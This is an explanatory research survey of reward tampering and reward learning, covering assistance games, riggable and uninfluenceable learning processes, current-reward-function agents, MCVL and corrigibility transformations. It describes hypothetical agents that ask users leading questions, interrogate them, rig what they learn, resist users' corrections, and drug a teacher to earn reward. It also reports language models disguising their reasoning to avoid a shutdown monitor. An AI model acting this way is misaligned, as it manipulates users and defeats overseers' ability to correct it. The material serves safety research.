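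**The intended reward doesn't influence how the world develops.** Suppose an assistant orders stock for a shop whose owner wants to retire. Her wish will affect the shop whatever the assistant does, so her answers help the assistant forecast as well as serve her. It may steer the conversation toward her private plans because they help predict next month's sales. Everitt and colleagues note a similar problem with a different design, in which an agent might alter its own reward function just to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful about the world.

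**The guarantee assumes that the feedback doesn't enter the reward.** A developer might break this assumption by adding a bonus for favorable answers, perhaps to keep the assistant pleasant. In the plan A example, let the bonus be w times the value of the plan that the user names, 10 for "A" and 6 for "B". The assistant then expects 7.2 + 8w from the neutral question and 5 + 9.8w from the leading one, so it asks the leading question once w is above about 1.2. A smaller bonus does no damage here, but the diagram can no longer guarantee that, since the guarantee requires that there be no arrow from the feedback to the reward.

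### What the agent will do for information

Even when all three assumptions hold, the agent has an incentive to learn more, and it may try to do so in ways the user would hate. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences. Ward worries that an assistant could use a person as an "information pump", and observes that some manipulation is informative. For example, whether someone gives in to a threat reveals something about what she values.

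In the plan A example, an assistant that always learned the truth would expect a reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, compared with 7.2 from asking the neutral question. It can therefore gain up to 0.8 from any method that gives a perfect answer, including reading her private messages or cross-examining her. If the assistant knows that she would mind such methods by more than 0.8, it won't use them. If the designer left her dislike of interrogation out of the possible rewards, nothing in the learning rule prevents the assistant from interrogating her.

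The assistant asks a question only if some answer could change what it does. Suppose it asks the neutral question and can then ask it again, with errors independent of the first. If she said "A", asking again gains nothing, because the assistant would carry out plan A even if her second answer were "B". If she said "B", asking again raises the expected value from 5.4 to 5.76, because an "A" would change its choice of plan. For the same reason, the assistant may stop listening to a user who is still trying to correct it, which is a serious problem if its model of the user is wrong (see "When the agent misreads the human").

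### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could only solve very small assistance games. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work used small grids, about ten or fewer possible rewards, and goals such as collecting lemons. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a project on a related game in which the robot also had to track what the human believed. Simulating the human was easy, but finding the robot's best policy was hard because so much was hidden from the robot.

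Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simulated version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A human tries to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The game has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players get a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

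Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed because an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks wrongly at first, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. They tested the assistants with a simulated human in 1,000 games, using houses that had not appeared in training.

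| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant received reward only for its own actions, along with some extra training to place correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that with this reward the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

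The assistants' performance depended heavily on which simulated human they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, including one trained to be approximately noisily expert. After three minutes, that model had finished 79% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. Assistants that trained with models of this kind did worst when paired with the other simulated humans. The best assistants trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players recorded over 18 sessions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) had already found in a simpler setting that an assistant can do more harm than good if it ignores that the human is still learning.

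Sixteen people then played with the assistant, each building the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections, because when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the other misplaced ones.

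These results all measure helpfulness. Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception, but their experiments don't test this. The assistant could only move around and place or break blocks, and its training reward was computed from the true plan of the house, so it had no rating to inflate. They also didn't compare it with an assistant trained by RLHF, because people would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The study is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful scale, but the claim that they prevent manipulation still relies on arguments like the one from Everitt and colleagues.

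In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the human and assistant play repeatedly. They measure an algorithm by its *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the pair received and the reward they would have received under the best joint policy in hindsight.

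### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a developer could train a chatbot this way, but leave the training to future work. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden parameter would be a description of a task a user might want done. One language model would play the user, and another, given the description, would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the hidden parameter could be a set of tests the code has to pass. An assistant trained over many turns under this kind of uncertainty would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions and to look for bugs the user would miss.

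An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge, so Laidlaw and colleagues expect less incentive for deception. However, the assistant would now be maximizing the judge's score, so it would have an incentive to exploit any weakness in the judge, much as it would with a reward model. Hidden tests are harder to pass with a misleading answer, but they only help with tasks that a test can check.

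Other researchers try to avoid relying on any beliefs about rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) objects that assistance games require a model of the person's reward function, and that a slightly wrong model can lead to catastrophic results. Its alternative is to increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly how much her own actions determine what happens later. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a project included in the online list *Assistance games, assistive agents*, applies the idea to language models. Such an assistant tries to leave its user able to get either plan A or plan B, without needing to know which she wants.

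## When the agent can steer what it learns

An assistant that treats feedback as evidence and has an accurate human model can't plan to become convinced that its user wants the more valuable plan. This holds for one way of turning experience into a reward function. Developers could choose many others, some of which let the agent push the result toward whatever reward function is easiest to satisfy.

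In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) named this behavior and described how to avoid it completely in agents that keep probability distributions over utility functions. At the time, nobody knew how to build general agents of that kind. Armstrong and colleagues later studied the same problem for learning rules in general and distinguished two conditions that a rule can meet.

### A rule from histories to rewards

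In their setup the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The full sequence of actions and observations is a *complete history*, h. Each candidate reward function R gives every complete history a number. A *reward learning process* is a conditional probability distribution

P(R | h)

which gives the probability of each candidate after each complete history. The definition is very broad. It covers Bayesian inference, but also a rule such as "ask the programmer and adopt whatever she names", and even an agent that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it.

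The agent knows the rule and plans around it. It values a policy π by the score it expects from the reward function it will end up with:

value of π = sum over h of P(h | π) × [sum over R of P(R | h) × R(h)]

Inside the brackets, the history determines both how well the agent did and the standard for judging its performance. The agent can therefore raise the value by doing better on a given standard or by arriving at an easier one.

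The running example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and permanently adopts the matching reward function. Rewards come more easily in banking, so a child who adopts the banker reward function gets 10 and one who adopts the doctor reward function gets 1. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, named for the answers the mother and father would give, in that order. In BD, for example, the mother would say banker and the father doctor.

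### Uninfluenceable and unriggable

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change, so that experience just tells the agent which facts hold. Formally, there has to be a fixed rule P(R | μ), which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that for every complete history

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

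Here P(μ | h) is the agent's Bayesian belief about its environment after history h. This belief depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with, so the same process can be uninfluenceable for one agent but not for another.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition. The agent's policy may change what it learns in a particular case, but not on average. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by P(R | h). (A 50:50 average of the banker and doctor reward functions is itself a reward function, which pays half of what each would pay.) The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history k,

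sum over h of P(h | k, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Substituting the first formula into the second turns the sum over histories into the agent's average future belief about its environment. That average equals its present belief whatever policy π it follows, so the result does not depend on π.

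### What the child believes about its parents

The child's rule never changes in the example. Only its prior does, and that is enough to produce all three kinds of process.

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
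| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents always agree, the fixed rule is banker in BB and doctor in DD, and the child can find out which environment it is in by asking either parent. But if the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor, the child isn't learning, because it picks its career by choosing whom to ask.

The middle prior is harder to judge because neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker". Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that the process is influenceable. They assume that a fixed rule exists and examine what it would have to imply about BD.

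1. The child asks the mother and hears "banker". BB and BD remain, equally likely, and the process now gives the banker reward function probability 1. So ½ P(banker | BB) + ½ P(banker | BD) = 1. No probability exceeds 1, so P(banker | BD) = 1.
2. The child asks the father instead and hears "doctor". BD and DD remain, equally likely, and the process gives the doctor reward function probability 1. By the same reasoning P(doctor | BD) = 1, so P(banker | BD) = 0.

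P(banker | BD) can't be both 1 and 0, so no such rule exists. When the parents disagree, there is no fact about the right career that the child could discover.

Ryan Carey, one of Everitt's coauthors on causal incentives, drew a comparison with medical trials in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). He guessed that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one is like a treatment with no effect on average. The example of the parents fits this comparison well. Switching from the mother to the father turns a banker into a doctor in BD and a doctor into a banker in DB, and the two effects cancel because the child finds BD and DB equally likely.

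### Why honest updating can't drift

If a process is unriggable, the average reward function e also makes sense partway through a history, and it obeys a simple equation. For every partial history k and every action a,

e(k) = sum over o of P(o | k, a) × e(k, a, o)

where o is the next observation. The expected next value equals the present value, whichever action the agent takes. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present one is known as a *martingale*, and a gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example.

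A Bayesian agent's current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. If an assistant expects that tomorrow it will, on average, assign probability 0.7 to its user wanting plan A, it should assign 0.7 today. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) explains that if merely contemplating the data one expects gave a reason to change one's probabilities, the original model must have been faulty or incomplete. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test language models. If a model's initial belief predicts which way its belief will move as it reasons, the movement does not come from new evidence.

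A process can pass such a test and still be riggable. A child who knows its parents disagree, and has already decided to ask the mother, can assign probability 1 to the banker reward function from the start and never revise it. Its beliefs are consistent, but it has still chosen its own reward. An earlier post in the same line of work, *Reward function learning the learning process*, therefore requires an unriggable process to be both Bayesian and independent of the agent's policy.

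The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion to the paper, makes the same point with a coin that has been tossed but not yet seen. The side showing will determine the agent's reward function. If the agent looks, it becomes certain of heads or tails, with equal chances of each. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50:50. Looking therefore changes the agent's uncertainty but not its average belief. If the agent turns the coin to heads by hand, it also becomes certain, but of a result it chose. The rule "believe whatever the coin shows" treats looking and turning alike.

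### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent with an unriggable learning process can still do something its designers would object to. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, it may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so that an agent playing white would get a reward of 1 if white doesn't win.

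The swap doesn't affect the average, because the agent has a 1/2 chance of ending up with the reward for a white win either way. The process is therefore unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning it. Ignoring draws, it might win half its games against an equally strong opponent if it played to win. After the swap, it can get close to the full reward every time.

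Unriggability constrains only the average reward function, but the agent here gains by changing which reward function goes with which situation. Even completely reversing these pairings can leave the average unchanged.

### When the two conditions coincide

Unriggability and uninfluenceability become equivalent, in a sense, if one allows enough possible environments. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, with its own set of environments and its own prior. The two processes give the same predictions of what the agent will observe after every history, and the same average reward function e(h) for every complete history. Every policy therefore has the same value under both, so the same behavior is optimal.

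*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an intuition for this using a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost is as likely to favor banking as medicine, the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, just as when the parents' answers were independent. The child can't tell the two stories apart from anything it observes. But with the ghost, there is only one fact to learn, the ghost's opinion, and asking either parent reveals it.

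The proof itself uses a construction with no story behind it. For the independent parents, one version assigns these reward functions to the four environments:

| Environment | Assigned reward function |
|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor |
| BD or DB | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor |
| DD | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker |

When the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain, and the average of their entries is exactly the banker reward function, as the original rule requires. But the reward function in BB now penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. In a variant where the parents write down their answers beforehand and the child sees both after choosing, the theorem needs twelve additional environments that can't exist, because in them the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The theorem is an algebraic result and doesn't guarantee that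 the facts in question are real.

Suppose a hidden fact settles which color ought to win the chess agent's game, and the coin always lands in a way that reveals it. Heads means white ought to win if the agent left the rewards alone, and tails means white ought to win if it swapped them. The agent sees the same odds as before and adopts the same reward functions in the same circumstances. The learning process is now uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does can change which color ought to win. The agent still swaps, since swapping puts it on the side that ought to lose. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether coins behave that way. Real coins don't, so an agent that reasons over realistic environments can't justify the swap this way, but the formula alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

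Unriggable processes that lack a common cause of this kind are also fragile. They depend on BD and DB having exactly equal probabilities, and almost any further information upsets the balance. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives the example of the child finding a parent's diary. If the diary is the father's and shows that he will say doctor, asking him leads to the doctor reward function for certain, while asking the mother still gives an even chance of banker. The expected rewards are 1 for asking the father and 5.5 for asking the mother, so the child will ask the mother. If the diary were the ghost's, the child's expectations about both parents would shift together, and the child could not steer the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

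### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable learning process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows. If the child asks her, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. If it asks the father, it gets 1, so it asks her. Yet asking the father would have been worth 10 rather than 9 by the banker reward function, and 1 rather than 0 by the doctor reward function.

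Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy would score higher under every candidate reward function, whatever happens. They prove that the optimal policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when one can relabel its reward functions so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabeling replaces each candidate with another reward function and preserves mixtures, so if one candidate was a 30:70 mixture of two others, its replacement is the same mixture of their replacements. It does not change which history leads to which label.

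The core of the proof is a small table. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead on average to different reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The proof relabels these functions so that they give the following rewards.

| | Pays if the agent takes a | Pays if the agent takes a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ (adopted after a) | 1 | 2 |
| R₂ (adopted after a′) | −1 | 0 |

Both reward functions give a′ 1 more than a. But if the agent takes a, it learns R₁ and scores 1, and if it takes a′, it learns R₂ and scores 0, so it takes a.

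The theorem shows that the structure of a riggable process can't by itself guarantee that the agent won't waste reward, since the same structure with different reward values produces the failure. Not every riggable agent wastes reward, though. Without the penalty, the child loses no reward by asking the mother, and the relabeled rewards in the proof are contrived. The lack of a guarantee is still a serious worry if, as Armstrong and colleagues expect, almost any process that people can modify while it runs is riggable (see "When the human's preferences change").

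### The child in a grid

To see these failures in a learning system, Armstrong and colleagues put the child in a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, taking the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor reward function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An episode ends when the child takes either object or walks into a wall. The first parent the child visits settles its reward function. Until then, it has a 50:50 average of the two.

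They trained two agents with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each state, and ran it 1,000 times for each setup. The standard agent uses the rule just described. The comparison agent uses a "counterfactual" version, in which the right reward function is the one the agent would have learned by going straight to the mother (see "Optimizing a reward function the agent cannot change"). The paper stipulates that this version is correct, so the mother's answer is true by definition.

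| Environments in the prior | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD only | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD only | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four, equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB or DD, equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

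In the first setup the agent already knows that the mother will say banker, but its rule selects the banker reward function only if her answer appears in its history. So it walks two squares to her, two squares back and one to the money, and gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Going straight to the money would be 0.4 better under either reward function, so by making the trip the agent sacrifices reward with certainty. The comparison agent can already predict her answer, so it doesn't need to hear it and gets 9.9.

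In the second setup, the agent goes wrong in the opposite direction, by avoiding both parents. It knows that both will say doctor, but as long as it asks neither, it keeps a weight of ½ on the banker reward function. Taking the money is then worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it, compared with 0.7 for asking the father and fetching the stethoscope. By the mother's answer, the money is worth nothing, and the agent's true reward is −0.1.

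The process is riggable here even though the parents agree, because the agent can choose whether to learn. The problem is the 50:50 starting point, since an agent that is certain what it would hear has no good reason to be undecided beforehand. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* describes this inconsistency.

*Learning and manipulating learning* shows how easily a sensible-sounding rule creates the same gap. An AI system is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Its rule is to work out which guard tells the truth and, once it is sure, to ask that guard and believe the answer. Suppose the system is nearly sure that the truthful guard would say "cake", and death is easier to provide. Its reward doesn't change until its confidence reaches 1, so it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the time to force a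 different answer out of the guard. The post adds that Bayesian updating combined with function approximation, such as a neural network, may also be exploitable.

In the third setup the learning process is unriggable, and the agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it fetches the wrong object and ends with −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. This result depends mostly on the paper's stipulation that the mother's answer is the correct one. Had the paper made the father's answer correct, the standard agent would have earned its full 5.2, and an agent that asked the mother would have averaged 2.25. The setup shows that an agent with an unriggable learning process will ask whichever parent is easier to reach, but it doesn't establish which parent the agent should ask.

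One can work out all of these optimal policies by hand, and the runs show that ordinary trial and error finds them. An agent therefore needs no special sophistication to avoid a question whose answer would lower its reward. The runs don't indicate how often larger systems would behave this way, and in the third setup learning was slow even with only twelve squares.

### Sorting the plan A assistants

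The two assistants that had to choose between plan A and plan B fit these definitions once we write down their learning rules. The signal-maximizing assistant assumes that whatever the user answers is what she wants. Its learning process is riggable because the leading question produces the answer "A" far more often than the neutral one.

The assistant that treats feedback as evidence has an unriggable learning process, because its average belief stays at 0.5 whichever question it asks. The process is also uninfluenceable, because what the user wants is a fixed fact that determines the right reward function in every environment, and the assistant's probabilities are its beliefs about that fact. In Armstrong's comparison with the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the intended reward and the environment together correspond to the environment and the fixed rule here.

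Suppose an assistant in the middle category can either ask the neutral question or toss a coin, and takes the result of either as settling what she wants. Both methods lead to A half the time, so it can't shift the average. Its average reward is 8 with either method, but she gets 7.2 on average if it asks and only 4 if it tosses. If asking carries even a small penalty, it tosses the coin. *Uninfluenceable agents*, an early post that separated this problem from rigging, traces it to agents that randomize their own preferences. An evidence-treating assistant would have no reason to toss the coin, because the result gives no evidence about what she wants.

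Whether a learning process counts as uninfluenceable depends on what the assistant believes. Suppose an assistant treats answers as evidence but wrongly assumes that the leading question gets a true answer 90% of the time. Under its own prior, the process is uninfluenceable, and it expects its belief in A to average 0.5 after either question. In reality the leading question gets "A" 95% of the time, so the assistant's belief after asking it averages 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The assistant has no incentive to cause this drift because it doesn't predict it, but the user is no better off than if the drift were intended.

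### A fixed reward can still count feedback

Uninfluenceability does not constrain what the learned reward function rewards. A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. If the learning process gives this function probability 1 after every history, the agent's actions cannot change what it learns, so the process meets both conditions. The agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter concludes that the approach is probably a dead end unless it adds constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

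Because of the same gap, the signal-maximizing assistant can avoid being classed as rigging. We can describe it as having a single permanent reward function that gives 10 when she names A and 6 when she names B, rather than as learning from her answer which of two reward functions to adopt. It then has nothing to learn or rig, but it still prefers the leading question, with an expected reward of 9.8 against 8. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that any learning process can be folded into one combined reward function over histories, and that nobody can tell from that function whether the process was riggable. They say their paper is about whether a learning process is bad, not whether the agent's behavior is.

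The condition therefore protects a user only if two others also hold. First, the fixed facts must be facts about what she wants, which can fail even when the learning is sound. In the guards example, an AI system that asks one guard at random and believes the answer is learning properly by the post's standard, but half the time it learns from the liar. Second, the candidate reward functions must leave out her feedback, which was one of the assumptions behind the argument for direct learning.

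## Optimizing a reward function the agent cannot change

An agent that can rewrite its reward function has no reason to do so if it never judges its plans by the rewritten version. It can instead judge every plan by its current reward function, or by the one that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. However, both designs can respond badly when the user makes a legitimate correction.

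### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who proposed it for agents that can rewrite all of their own code. At time k, a standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

sum over t > k of R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t stands for the reward settings in place at that time. The agent can raise this sum by changing later settings. A *current-reward-function agent* maximizes

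sum over t > k of R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent still considers future states, but it evaluates all of them using the reward function's present settings. Those settings already exist when the agent acts, so it can't change them.

The user may still update the settings later, and the agent will then pursue something else. It might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* (TI). A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow the later settings, and plans accordingly. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if all its later actions would follow the present settings.

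A small version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid separates these agents. Suppose there are ten steps, one rock and one diamond. The settings start out wrong, at +1 for a rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond, and the user reverses both if the agent passes her. The agent has three routes:

- straight past the user, which leaves 8 steps with something in the goal area
- around the user, which leaves 6
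- around the user and over the tile that flips the diamond setting to +1, which leaves 5

Each agent assigns these scores to the routes:

| Agent | Past the user | Around the user | Over the tile | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| TI-considering | −8 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| TI-ignoring | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The standard agent steps on the tile and earns 2 per step for delivering both objects. The TI-considering agent predicts that it would deliver the diamond after meeting the user, which earns −1 for 8 steps under the present settings, so it goes around her and delivers the rock. It also stays off the tile, because after stepping on it, it would deliver a diamond as well, which would cancel out the rock. The TI-ignoring agent takes the shortest route to deliver the rock, meets the user on the way, and delivers the diamond instead. Everitt and colleagues reach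 the same conclusions for optimal agents in their full grid.

The TI-ignoring agent does well partly because the user stands on its direct route. It doesn't resist correction, but it has no reason to seek it, so if she stood elsewhere, it would deliver the rock without visiting her.

### What the two versions assume

Both versions require the reward settings to be private, like the data in direct learning, so that they affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can inspect the settings, the agent may have a reason to change them, for example to convince others that it will cooperate. Both versions also require the reward function to be *state-based*, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the settings at the time. A function that gave extra reward when its settings had not been changed would break this assumption.

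Under these two assumptions, the TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. The TI-considering agent might still change the settings to learn something from the user's reaction, unless we also assume that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop. Under all three assumptions, the TI-considering agent's only instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it.

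Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A TI-considering agent protects a correct reward function from bugs and intruders, but it also tries to stop the user from fixing a wrong one.

Developers may determine whether human overrides affect an agent's learning without meaning to, through their choice of algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, so overriding that action affects Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a corrective reward that cancels this difference, so that Sarsa learns as if nobody had intervened.

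*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is a poor guide to how it behaves when its actions are modified. *On-policy* algorithms like Sarsa learn about the policy they are following, while *off-policy* algorithms like Q-learning can learn about a different one. One generalization of Sarsa is on-policy but eventually behaves like Q-learning, while other on-policy methods do not.

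### A version that learns

Current-reward-function optimization was mostly a theoretical idea until Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned it into a training method, MCVL. It adds a check to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The agent has a new experience, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the reward is close to what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the program accepts the experience.
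2. Otherwise, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores the behavior of both copies with the agent's present reward model and value estimates.
4. It discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

The program thus predicts how learning would change the agent's behavior and evaluates the change by the agent's current values, much as a TI-considering agent does. If every policy's score is within ε of its true value, the check rejects every experience that would lower the true value of the agent's policy by more than 2ε.

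In one test, a switch in a rocks-and-diamonds grid changed the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary algorithm exploited the switch, while MCVL rejected the experiences that would have taught it to push rocks. Across four grids and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

The method depends on starting with good values, so Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent on data with little or no reward hacking. For the grids, they removed the exploit, and for the robots, they used random behavior, which rarely triggers it. In a box-moving grid, 300 steps of this pretraining were enough in all ten runs, but MCVL without pretraining did no better than the ordinary algorithm.

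They also tried the simplest way to keep a reward function from changing, which is to freeze the reward model after pretraining and drop the check. The resulting agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments, so much of the benefit may come from good initial data. It failed badly where the frozen model contained errors, and in one grid it went back to exploiting the reward.

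None of these tests started with the wrong reward, unlike the grid in Everitt and colleagues. On that grid, the check would work against the user. If she penalized a rock, learning from this would lead the agent to leave rocks alone. The current reward model would score that behavior lower, so the program would discard her correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

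### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to build agents that foresee changes to their goals and still accept them. To reach its target in Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests. The agent detours to press the button if the designer penalizes refusals, and it triggers requests on purpose if the designer rewards acceptance.

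In Hudson's solution, the agent can refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking one. Its reward for each action is the value the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards.

Suppose the target is worth 10, pressing the button first costs 1, and a shutdown request arrives half the time on the direct route. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

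| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. Like the TI-ignoring agent, it scores its actions as if its goal would persist. But Hudson points out that the earlier work on interruptible agents, the source of the TI-ignoring idea, has to leave the agent and the shutdown signals out of its description of the world. The transformation still works when the agent knows an update will change it.

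The method doesn't work for a goal that values its own survival for its own sake. Every way of blocking updates must also have some downside for the agent, because the agent would be indifferent to one that had none. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behavior in grid environments. Describing the transformed goal in language models' prompts also sharply reduced how often they disguised their written reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. This shows that models can follow such a goal when a prompt states it, which is easier than training a model to hold it.

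### The reward that would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the counterfactual approach with the example of a reward written on a note in an envelope. If an agent must maximize the reward someone wrote an hour ago, it can't change that reward. If it must maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own note. Under the counterfactual approach, it must maximize the reward that would have been there an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note gives it no evidence about what the reward would have been.

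The same idea makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Choose a fixed safe policy π. For each possible environment μ, the counterfactual process gives the reward function R the probability

P(R | μ) = sum over h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

Here h is a complete history and P(R | h) is the original learning rule. The formula averages P(R | h) over the histories that the safe policy could produce in that environment, weighted by how likely each one is. It doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy, so the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in.

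The comparison agent in the child's grid used this design, with a safe policy of walking straight to the mother. The formula also works with other safe policies. If the safe policy were to choose a parent by coin toss, and the parents disagreed, the banker and doctor reward functions would each get a probability of ½. The child would then become a banker, because half of 10 is more than half of 1. The process would still be uninfluenceable, but it would no longer follow either parent's advice.

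In the plan A example, let the safe policy be to ask the neutral question. The assistant then earns a reward of 10 or 6 if it carries out the plan that the user would name in reply. If it asks the neutral question, it expects a reward of 8. If it asks the leading question, her answer doesn't indicate what she would have said to the neutral one, so it carries out plan A and expects 5. It therefore asks the neutral question, and she gets 7.2, the same as from the assistant that treats feedback as evidence.

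These two assistants can still behave differently. Suppose plan A were worth 100 to a user who wants it. After hearing "B" in reply to the neutral question, the assistant that treats feedback as evidence would carry out A, because a 10% chance of 100 is worth more than a 90% chance of 6. The counterfactual assistant would carry out B, because it treats the neutral answer as correct by definition. It doesn't need to estimate how often she makes mistakes, but it can't compensate for them.

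### Choosing the safe policy and estimating its result

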